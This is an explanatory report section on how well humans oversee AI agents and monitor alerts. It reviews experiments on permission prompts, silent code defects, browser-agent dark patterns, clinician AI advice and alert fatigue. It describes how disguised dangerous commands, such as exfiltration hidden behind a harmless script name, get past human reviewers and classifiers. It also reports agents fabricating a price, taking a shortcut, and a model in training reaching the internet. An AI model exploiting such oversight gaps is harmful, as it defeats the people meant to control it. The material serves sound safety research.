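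Both teams had assumed that once the crews were following written procedures, they no longer had to work out what was wrong. That mistake is worrying for anyone applying these methods to AI, because most of an overseer's job is working out what an agent is doing. Analysts were sometimes too pessimistic as well. Crews that started emergency cooling too late to meet one deadline all met the next, although most teams had expected the first failure to make a second more likely. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so a company can't treat any of them as a worst case.

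Results also depend heavily on the analyst. Kohlhepp warns that small input changes can shift an estimate by several orders of magnitude. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* describes the spread of calculated and experimental results as "close to three digits", which presumably means a factor of nearly 1,000.

These methods can still help a company decide what to test, because they require analysts to ask what could go wrong at each step of a task. But the resulting probability is far too uncertain to show that a team meets a limit of 11%, let alone 1%. If a company can't test a particular emergency, testing the most similar one it can stage would give better evidence than a calculation.

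## What tests of people overseeing AI have found

Researchers who study people overseeing AI usually test either the ability to respond to a warning or the ability to spot an error that nothing has flagged. A person may have either ability without the other. For example, someone who finds bugs well when asked to look for them may ignore the fortieth alert of a shift. An organisation that relies on a monitor and an overseer mainly needs evidence about responses to warnings, but evidence about unflagged errors matters for the dangerous actions that the monitor misses.

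A study's result applies to real oversight work only if participants had a realistic workload, dangerous cases were rare, the participants were representative users, and the researchers recorded what people did. Few studies fully meet even two of these conditions.

### Flagged and unflagged errors in code

The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* tested both abilities in the same people. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks, and had to get the code past automatic checks before handing it over. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a silent defect that the checks did not catch. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

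Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should then be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each defect:

| Step | Silent defects that got this far |
|---|---|
| Participant received the defective code | 71 |
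| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from a general check and from reading the code.

The biggest drop, from 65 to 40, came mostly from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. Once the revealing evidence was on the screen, participants recognised the defect 30 times out of 35. This is encouraging for warnings, because a specific warning shows the overseer this kind of evidence. However, these participants had gone looking for the evidence, so they probably understood it better than a busy person would from an alert.

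People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more useful. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves about 0.9 points more thorough on the one they caught. But these ratings did not show which participants checked more than others.

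The 39% is an average over very different cases. Only 1 of 12 people fixed a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, while 9 of 12 fixed the billing defect. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company therefore can't assume that its own reviewers would fix 39% of defects, or that people who use agents every day would do better.

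Participants also fixed more silent defects once they had reason to be suspicious. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and the share they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said that failing a task they thought had gone well made them suspect a trap. The 28% is therefore a better guide to how often an unsuspecting overseer would fix such defects, but it is based on only 36 defects, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%.

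The results for visible failures are harder to use. According to the paper, participants readily identified these errors, but it gives no rate, and they were unlikely to miss one because they could not hand over the code until the checks passed. A failed check therefore resembled a permission prompt that stops the agent more than a notification that arrives while the overseer is doing something else. Participants also had no other duties, and four of their six tasks contained an error. The experiment shows that people respond to a specific message when it blocks their only task, but most overseers work in much harder conditions.

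### Dangerous commands in permission prompts

A permission prompt stops the person at a command without marking it as dangerous, so it falls between a warning and an unflagged error. Two large tests have measured how often people refuse dangerous commands. One is Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, described earlier. The other is a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the game's results, which cover more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

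| | Anthropic's experiment | Browser game |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | One per session | About 34% of commands |
| What participants knew | That someone was evaluating them, but not on what | That they had to stop threats |
| Other work | A coding task | None |
| Dangerous commands refused | 13.6% | About 66% |

The difference between 13.6% and 66% is probably the clearest sign of how much test conditions matter. If people in both tests could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones equally well, a criterion about 1.5 standard deviations stricter could explain the difference. That is close to the shift of 1.8 that Caruso and colleagues found when targets were rare. But the two tests also used different people and commands, and some of the paid testers may have clicked without reading. Neither source gives the overall share of harmless commands that people refused, so we can't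 separate the effect of the criterion from that of sensitivity.

#### Which commands players missed

The game is more useful for showing which commands are hard to recognise. Players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer, but 35% of those that went beyond the task, such as reading stored passwords. The most commonly missed threat was `npm run analyze`, which 65% of players approved. The command runs a script with a harmless name. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside address, but players had only seconds to read it. They missed 52.5% of the three threats of this type and 28.4% of other attempts to send data out or run hostile code.

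Players also blocked many safe commands. They refused 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, a routine task for developers. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands.

The average play had about ten commands, three or four of them threats, so the game can't show what happens after hours of harmless prompts. Misses rose towards the end of plays, but according to the page, players may have been rushing to finish before the clock ran out. The players were volunteers, many probably from the technology forum Hacker News, where the game attracted attention. Some may have played more than once.

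#### Comparing people with a classifier

Anthropic also ran its auto mode classifier on the commands its testers saw. Anthropic's totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier agreed:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of the 116 it allowed, so they did worst where a second check would have been most useful. The classifier and testers together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier alone. If their failures had been independent, they would have stopped about 90.5%. The counts are small, and many testers may have seen the same few commands, but these results are a good reason not to assume that a person will catch what a monitor misses.

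The true refusal rate at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they may have cared less about damage than developers would on their own projects. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic published the result when it announced that auto mode would replace manual approval as the default, so it had a reason to welcome a low refusal rate among people.

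Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users choose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may be doing different work.

### Agents that operate a web browser

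Some agents use websites as a person would, clicking buttons and filling in forms. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied whether people overseeing such an agent notice dark patterns. These are designs, such as consent boxes that are already ticked, that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's agent Operator on eight others. The researchers did not tell them what the study was about.

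On average across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when overseeing the agent. The results varied a great deal:

| Design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
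| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so one person changes a rate by about nine percentage points. According to the paper's text, oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows higher avoidance in ten, no change in four and lower avoidance in two.

The improvement did not come from better noticing. People said they had not noticed a manipulative design 66% of the time when overseeing the agent and 59% of the time when working alone. Several overseers looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen. Overseers often avoided the manipulation by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Operator itself may also explain part of the improvement, since the researchers chose it because it had avoided more dark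 patterns than the other agents they tried. A test that counts only harm avoided can therefore make overseers look more observant than they are.

The setting was also much easier than live oversight, because participants watched recordings of the agent and could pause them. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. Even so, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missing actions as the screen changed. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

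When Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action. Users of Claude Code, by contrast, approve 97% of permission prompts. One plausible reason is frequency. A participant who watches eight recordings sees few requests for confirmation, whereas Anthropic estimates that a developer may have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to prompts.

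In a later experiment, some of the same researchers used live websites instead of recordings. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of dividing work between an agent and its user, with 48 participants. The strategy affected how often participants encountered problematic actions more reliably than whether they could correct them. Participants encountered fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but they were not correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred.

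Harm can fall because an agent takes fewer dangerous actions, even if its overseer is no better at noticing them. Suppose an agent takes ten dangerous actions a week and its overseer stops half, so five cause harm. If better planning cuts the dangerous actions to four and the overseer still stops half, only two cause harm. A company that looked only at the fall from five to two might wrongly conclude that its overseer had become more alert. Based on interviews, Chen and colleagues also suggest that intervention depended partly on whether people could recognise when a risky moment called for their judgement.

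#### Checking finished work

Many overseers start a task, do something else and return when the agent has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested this with employees of a large technology company. In an opening study, 12 people used a browser agent for three tasks, such as working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. In the aquarium task, 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Six times, the agent failed to find the price for a child and made one up. Only three of the people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

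In a second study, 12 people judged results that the agent had already produced. Each person used three displays that summarised the agent's work in different ways. Overall, they recognised about 52% of wrong results as wrong and 92% of correct results as correct. The share of wrong results they recognised ranged from 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps to 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

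People who accepted wrong results often said the agent's process looked reasonable. How reasonable the process looks is a poor test of whether the result is right, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still use the wrong price.

In the second study, two-thirds of the results were wrong, and the participants' only job was to judge them. They spent roughly five to ten minutes on each result, thinking aloud as they worked. Even with this careful checking, they missed about half of the errors. An overseer who spent seven minutes on each of the 109 alerts in the earlier example would need nearly 13 hours a day.

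### Following an agent while it works

Fieldwork can help explain why live oversight is difficult, although it does not produce miss rates. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, studies a computational biology laboratory where scientists evaluate AI agents on ordinary research tasks.

They argue that watching an agent in real time is harder than reviewing its work afterwards, because the overseer has to interpret just as much information before the agent moves on. In their example, a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, which is as long as OpenAI gives its responders to decide on a severe alert.

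The laboratory's lead researcher read the work selectively. In one task, an agent had to label when a fruit fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines did not rise and fall in turn, something had gone wrong. This check takes seconds and depends more on knowing how flies walk than on knowing how the agent works.

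A quick check catches only some errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks plausible. In another task, the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group, and its answer was close enough to pass. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked.

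The biologists ran agents on prepared tasks and examined the records afterwards, so nobody was watching continuously. Their experience is good evidence of what an overseer would need to see, but not of whether the overseer would notice it in time.

A test that begins when an alert arrives also leaves out some of what overseers do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes oversight as a changing set of improvised practices that begins when developers configure an agent and plan its work, and continues as they verify the results. A developer who has restricted an agent's access may reasonably watch it less closely, but could look careless in a test with a standard setup.

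### Supervising robots

Robot supervision provides a cleaner test of whether warnings help, because researchers can run the same task with and without them. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (2024), Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues asked 22 people to supervise simulated robots moving along planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its path. Unless the supervisor redirected it within six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped.

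Each person supervised groups of three and six robots, with and without warnings, in sessions of two and a half minutes. The warning was an orange icon beside the robot's name in a list. Without it, the supervisor had to spot the drift on the map.

Warnings cut the average time to redirect a drifting robot by about 2.1 seconds with six robots and about 1.0 second with three. In the six-robot sessions, the median number of robots that stopped completely was two without warnings and zero with them. When warnings were on, supervisors responded about as quickly with six robots as with three, so the warnings largely removed the delay from having more places to look.

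This is good evidence that a warning can help more when a person has more to watch. But the number of problems stayed the same as the number of robots increased, so supervisors had more to search through but no more decisions to make. If doubling the robots had also doubled the warnings, supervisors might have fallen behind.

How much two seconds matter depends on how much time is available. They are a third of the six seconds before a drifting robot might stop. For a driver whose car asks them to take over, they would be a fifth of the ten seconds that the UN regulation normally allows before the car begins to stop itself. For an engineer with 30 minutes to pause an AI agent, they would hardly matter compared with whether the engineer responded at all.

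The robot experiment can't answer that question. Warnings arrived constantly, and every one reflected a real drift, although some needed no action because the robot would have corrected itself. The supervisors were mostly students aged 19 to 28, and they had seen the warnings in a tutorial just beforehand. One of the 22 chose to watch the robots without ever intervening, and the researchers removed that person from the analysis. Removing them makes sense in a study of how warnings affect active supervisors, but in a safety test it would have removed the most important result, because a supervisor who never responds misses every warning.

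### Doctors and nurses

Medical studies have the most representative participants. In 2022 or later, researchers at Imperial College London put intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a nurse played by a member of the team. The doctors chose doses of fluid and a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They then saw invented recommendations attributed to an AI system, some of them dangerously high or low, and could change their doses.

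Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, reported where 19 of the doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen about 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. There was no clear increase in how often they looked at the explanations beside it, which designers often hope will help people recognise bad advice. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest difference. The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations were also unrelated to how much they looked at them.

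*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) gives results for all 38 doctors, apparently including the original 19, so the two papers are best treated as one experiment. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and said whether they would stop the AI system from giving the dose automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The abstract gives 92%, which also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind, and succeeded 5% of the time.

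These doctors did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Their d' was 1.51 and their criterion c was −0.20, which means they were slightly inclined to stop the AI. If they behaved the same way at work and 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, they would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. Staff on a busy ward would probably not tolerate so many interruptions for long.

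The test also made unsafe advice unusually easy to notice. The doctors had already chosen their own doses, so they could compare the AI's recommendation with a recent decision. The researchers asked about every recommendation, set no time limit and made the unsafe doses extreme. A third of the recommendations were unsafe. The experiment is good evidence that qualified people can reject bad advice when they stop to consider it, but it did not test whether they would stop to consider it on a busy shift.

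#### Nurses with good and bad predictions

The study mentioned earlier by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods is much larger, with 462 nursing students and nurses. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants each reviewed ten patients remotely and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. They sometimes worked without AI. At other times, they saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

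The prediction works somewhat like an alert. A high prediction for a stable patient resembles a false alert, and a low prediction for a patient in danger resembles a monitor failing to sound one. The most misleading predictions cut performance by more than 100%. If performance means the gap in concern between emergency and stable patients, this would mean participants were more worried about the stable patients than about the emergency patients.

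Participants followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, and the highlighted data made little difference even when they did not support it. This result and the doctors' eye movements suggest that adding an explanation to a warning may not protect people from a wrong severity rating.

The large number of participants makes this result more convincing than most in the field, and the researchers deliberately included both good and bad predictions. But nearly all of the participants were students, and rating concern is easier than leaving one patient to help another. Responses to ten cases in a row also can't show how a nurse would respond to an alert after a week of false alerts.

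Hospitals already use AI warning systems in which researchers could study whether staff notice alerts under real workloads. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* describes a 1,050-bed hospital in western Romania where an AI module has scored adult inpatients for signs of deterioration since September 2024 and sends prioritised alerts to the nursing stations. Researchers could record how long nurses take to reach a patient after such an alert, although they would still have to establish which alerts were true.

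### The conditions each study covered

The table compares the main experiments on the four conditions. *Looks Fine to Me* has separate rows for visible failures and silent defects because only the visible failures came with a warning.

| Study | What people had to notice | Realistic workload? | Dangerous cases rare? | Representative users? | Response recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous command in an ordinary prompt | Partly: coding in a test environment | Yes: one per session | Partly: professional testers, not on their own projects | Yes: refused or approved |
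| scalex.dev | Dangerous command in an ordinary prompt | No: time pressure but no other work | No: about 34% of commands | Unclear: anyone could play | Yes: refused or approved |
| *Looks Fine to Me*, visible failures | Failed check with an explanation | No: one task at a time | No: a third of tasks | Partly: mostly intermediate programmers | Partly: no rate for noticing |
| *Looks Fine to Me*, silent defects | Unflagged error | No: one task at a time | No: a third of tasks | Partly: mostly intermediate programmers | Yes: fixed or not |
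| Tang and colleagues | Manipulative design, mostly unflagged | No: recordings they could pause | No: one in every task | Partly: adults new to the agent's tasks | Partly: paused or skipped a recording |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, second study | Unflagged error in finished work | No: no other duties | No: two-thirds of results | Partly: staff with some experience of agents | Partly: a judgement, not an action |
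| Bahodi and colleagues | Drifting robot, with or without a warning | Partly: more robots, but no other duties | No: one every five seconds | No: mostly students | Yes: time to redirect the robot |
| Festor and colleagues | Unsafe advice, unflagged | Partly: realistic ward, no time pressure | No: a third of recommendations | Yes: intensive care doctors | Partly: said whether they would stop it |
| Ohio State University | Patient in danger, with good or bad predictions | No: one case at a time | No: a short series of varied cases | Partly: mostly students | Partly: a rating of concern |

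None of these experiments fully meets all four conditions. Anthropic's comes closest and has by far the lowest refusal rate. This doesn't show that realistic conditions always produce a rate that low, because the studies differ in many other ways. But the high rates come from tests in which people had good reason to expect trouble or were asked to judge every case, so they are weak evidence that an overseer would do as well at work.

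Anthropic's experiment did not test how people respond to a monitor's alert, the situation that matters most for a company with a monitor. Its testers saw a dangerous command in a prompt that looked like all the others, whereas an alert would warn them that something might be wrong. This warning could raise the response rate considerably, or very little if most alerts were false. To find out, researchers could run the same experiment with developers on their own projects, give half of them a monitor's alert with the dangerous command, and send both groups a realistic number of false alerts beforehand.

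## What to change when warnings are missed

A team can fail its test for several reasons at once, and the remedy for one may do nothing for the others. A louder alarm doesn't help a reviewer who heard the alarm and misread it. The record of each missed warning usually shows where the process broke down:

| Fault | Sign in the test record | Changes to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Undelivered | The monitor flagged the action, but no alert reached the console | Repair the connection |
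| Unseen | Nobody looked at the alert | Fewer alerts, grouping, ranking, a second sense, protected attention |
| Misunderstood | The reviewer's statement of the problem is wrong | Clearer content |
| Wrongly dismissed | The statement is right, but the reviewer closed the alert | A rule to pause when in doubt, like OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
| Too late | The pause came after the deadline | Grouping, ranking, more staff, an automatic pause |

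In the earlier example, a team handled 80 of 120 warnings correctly. Nobody looked at 10 of the others, and reviewers misunderstood 21. If reviewers looked at every warning and the later steps went as before, they would handle about 87 correctly. If they instead understood every warning they acknowledged, they would handle 100, so this company should work on the content of its warnings first. Both changes together would raise the total to about 109, but the remaining 11 misses would still exceed the limit of 7 in the worked design, so the company would need a third change. These figures are optimistic, because no change works perfectly and the unseen warnings may have arrived at the busiest moments.

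Diagnosing why a warning was missed matters because a clearer prompt doesn't help someone who never sees it. In most of the cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that involved user review, users never saw a prompt because they had approved everything in advance. Prompts were still part of the cause, because the paper concludes that too many uninformative ones drive users to allow everything.

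### Undelivered and unseen warnings

A company can often fix how warnings are delivered without asking anyone to behave differently. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has extended its monitors to the kinds of test they had not covered. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a network misconfiguration. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. One success can't establish a response rate, but it shows that a real alert can get from the monitors to a human reviewer. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

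If alerts arrive but nobody looks at them, the company can add a sound or a vibration to the visual alert, as aviation rules require for urgent alerts. But with 109 alerts a day, 9 of them true, a sound on every alert would interrupt the reviewer about 12 times for each true warning, so it makes more sense to use sound only for the most severe alerts.

### Clearer content

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient is allowed and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

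The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 27 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 32 |
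| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 44 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 43 |

Between the first version and the last, d' rose from 1.26 to 1.77 and the criterion c fell from 0.75 to 0.19, so people became better at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones and also readier to refuse. Most of the improvement came from providing more facts. Organising those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points is uncertain, with an interval that includes zero. Organising them this way made no difference for violations that depended on a link across several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either version.

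The last version took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description. Over 109 alerts, that adds half an hour a day. The participants also had no other work and saw an unsafe action half the time, so a busy reviewer might not read the extra text. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests a much shorter addition, which is to show whether the action can be undone.

#### Recommending a response

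A warning can draw attention to something without recommending what to do, or it can do both. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two in full games of chess with about 300 players from 55 countries. In some games, an AI tool showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked such moments as important. In the rest, the players had no help.

Recommended moves helped players more at the moment they appeared than signals that only called for attention, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. The attention signals improved later play as well. They gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move, but weaker players got less from them.

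When an overseer has only a few minutes to respond to an AI warning, "pause run 12" is probably the better message, since the overseer can investigate once the run has stopped. If an experienced reviewer has an hour and the right response is unclear, a signal that only calls for attention may be better. But the chess tool's advice was highly accurate, so we can't tell from the study what happens when only one alert in twelve is true. A company that adds recommendations should also test how reviewers handle the next few alerts that come without a recommendation.

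### Sending fewer alerts

Permission prompts are the best-documented case of too many requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and in August it reported 97%. Many users had already got rid of prompts themselves. As of June, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules to pre-approve some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

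Anthropic has replaced some permission prompts with a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. Anthropic reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The sandbox needs new configuration for each new capability, and it stops providing protection when a task needs wider network access. Anthropic has also replaced some prompts with auto mode, in which the classifier described earlier makes most of the decisions. The classifier misses some dangerous actions, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

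Cutting the number of prompts would not have been enough. An 84% reduction turns 50 prompts into 8, but Anthropic's testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

Grouping steps for approval is another way to ask users less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes products in which the user approves a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single prompts, so they evidently read many of them, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. But a plan can't show what the agent will discover or decide later, and a step such as "Send the report to the auditor" would still look fine in it.

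A monitor can also group alerts that have the same cause. In the busy night described earlier, a faulty update set off 14 false alerts, and a reviewer who worked through them in order reached the true warning about 50 minutes late. If the console had shown those 14 as one item, the reviewer could have opened the true warning within minutes. Ranking alerts by severity could also do this if the ranking is right. But if the software puts a true warning in the wrong group or near the bottom of the list, the reviewer may never open it, so the test should include a true warning that closely resembles a group of false ones.

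### The reviewer-capacity model

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models a reviewer who gets tired. An automated guard gives each of 125 coding-agent actions a risk score, allows those with low scores and passes the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

Load is the number of reviews so far, and C is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. At the 50th, the load is 25 above C, so reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25, or 0.5. Reliability falls to its minimum of 0.2 at the 65th review and stays there.

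| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to pass to the reviewer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions does about half of the reviews at the minimum reliability. A reviewer who sees 80 of them (64%) does only the last 16 at that level. The guard wrongly allows some dangerous actions, but the reviewer catches enough of the others to make up for it.

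In this model, more oversight can do harm. For example, at the 50th review, passing along a routine action with a 1% chance of being dangerous prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, dangerous actions. But it also lowers reliability by 0.02 for each later review until reliability reaches its minimum. If even one more dangerous action comes up for review before then, the extra review causes an average of 0.02 dangerous actions to be missed, four times as many as it prevents.

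This result comes from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, not from a study of people. Two-thirds of the simulated actions are dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and the fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, unlike Anthropic's testers. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes another simulation, in which the ranking of prompting policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. A company shouldn't adopt 64% as a target, but it can plot its own reviewers' hit rate against the number of alerts they have already handled that shift.

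### The case for keeping more alerts

The argument against cutting alerts is that nobody will then be warned of some hazards. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit high ground on its approach to Guam. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000). The radar facility had software to warn controllers when an aircraft flew too low, but staff had restricted it to stop numerous nuisance alerts. As a result, the warning worked only in a ring one nautical mile wide, 54 to 55 miles out, according to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997). The restriction was meant to be temporary, but nobody documented the agreement, and the restriction had been in place for two and a half years by the time of the crash.

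According to the accident findings on the FAA's website (2022), the unrestricted warning would have gone off about 64 seconds before impact, long enough for controllers to alert the crew and for the crew to climb. Another radar display did show a low-altitude alert, but only about six seconds before impact, and the controller did not notice it.

The accident does not prove that more alerts are always safer. The investigators attributed it mainly to the crew, and their conclusion about the 64 seconds holds only if a controller would have noticed the warning among the nuisance alerts. Studies of the cry-wolf effect differ on how likely that is. But staff did not have to silence the warning almost completely. Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored it with adjusted settings, which still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day.

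To choose between fewer and more alerts, a company has to compare the dangerous actions that the monitor never shows with those that reviewers see but miss. The tester can run both settings with the same seeded dangerous actions, each with its own realistic load of false alerts, and count how many actions end in a timely pause. The setting with more alerts is better if

response rate with more alerts / response rate with fewer > detection rate with fewer / detection rate with more

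Anthropic's full classifier catches 83% of dangerous actions, and its more sensitive first stage catches 93.4%, a ratio of 0.89. If a reviewer responds to 80% of warnings at the full classifier's 48 alerts a day, the first stage would be better only if that reviewer still responded to at least 71% (0.89 × 80%) at about 860 alerts a day, which seems very unlikely.

Real detection rates are hard to measure because an action that the monitor misses leaves no alert. OpenAI takes a random 5% of the activity that its first filter clears and reviews it further, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. If a monitor misses one dangerous action a day, a 5% sample would include one about every 20 days. Seeded actions give an answer sooner, but a random sample can reveal dangers that nobody thought to seed.

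### Protected attention and more staff

Sometimes alerts are clear and reasonably few, but reviewers still have too little time to check them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the system's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure how many errors each approach caught, so a company would have to test that.

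Protected attention means that one person handles alerts and has no tickets or reports to finish meanwhile. The research on complacency supports this arrangement, but it is expensive because covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. It is cheaper to have a colleague take over the reviewer's other duties whenever a burst of alerts begins.

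The capacity model gives a rough estimate of how much a second reviewer could help. Doubling one reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 cuts the share of dangerous actions let through from 42% to 22%, using the best setting for each capacity. Two reviewers with a capacity of 25 each, reviewing alternate actions, would do at least as well because each would tire half as fast.

Adding reviewers helps only if they can act on the warnings they notice. On flight 801, the first officer and flight engineer both noted the ground-proximity callouts, and the first officer called for the crew to abandon the landing, but the captain, who was flying, did not react properly. Every reviewer therefore needs the authority to pause a run without a colleague's agreement.

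### Pausing without waiting for the person

The largest comparison of warnings with automatic action comes from cars. *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, combined police crash reports with equipment data from 47 million vehicles. Vehicles that only warned the driver of a collision had 16% fewer front-to-rear crashes than vehicles without the feature, while those that could also brake by themselves had 49% fewer. The researchers did not assign the equipment at random, but they adjusted for differences such as driver age and weather, and the gap is large. In a later study by the same partnership, the crash reduction from automatic braking grew from 46% in older models to 52% in newer ones, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025).

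Similarly, engineers gave the F-16 fighter jet six different systems to warn pilots that they were about to hit the ground, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the accident rate did not change. The warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off, and no warning could save a pilot who had lost consciousness. The US Air Force then added software that pulls the aircraft up automatically. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the software has saved 12 pilots since September 2014. Its developers required it to have no nuisance activations, a standard that monitors for AI agents are far from meeting.

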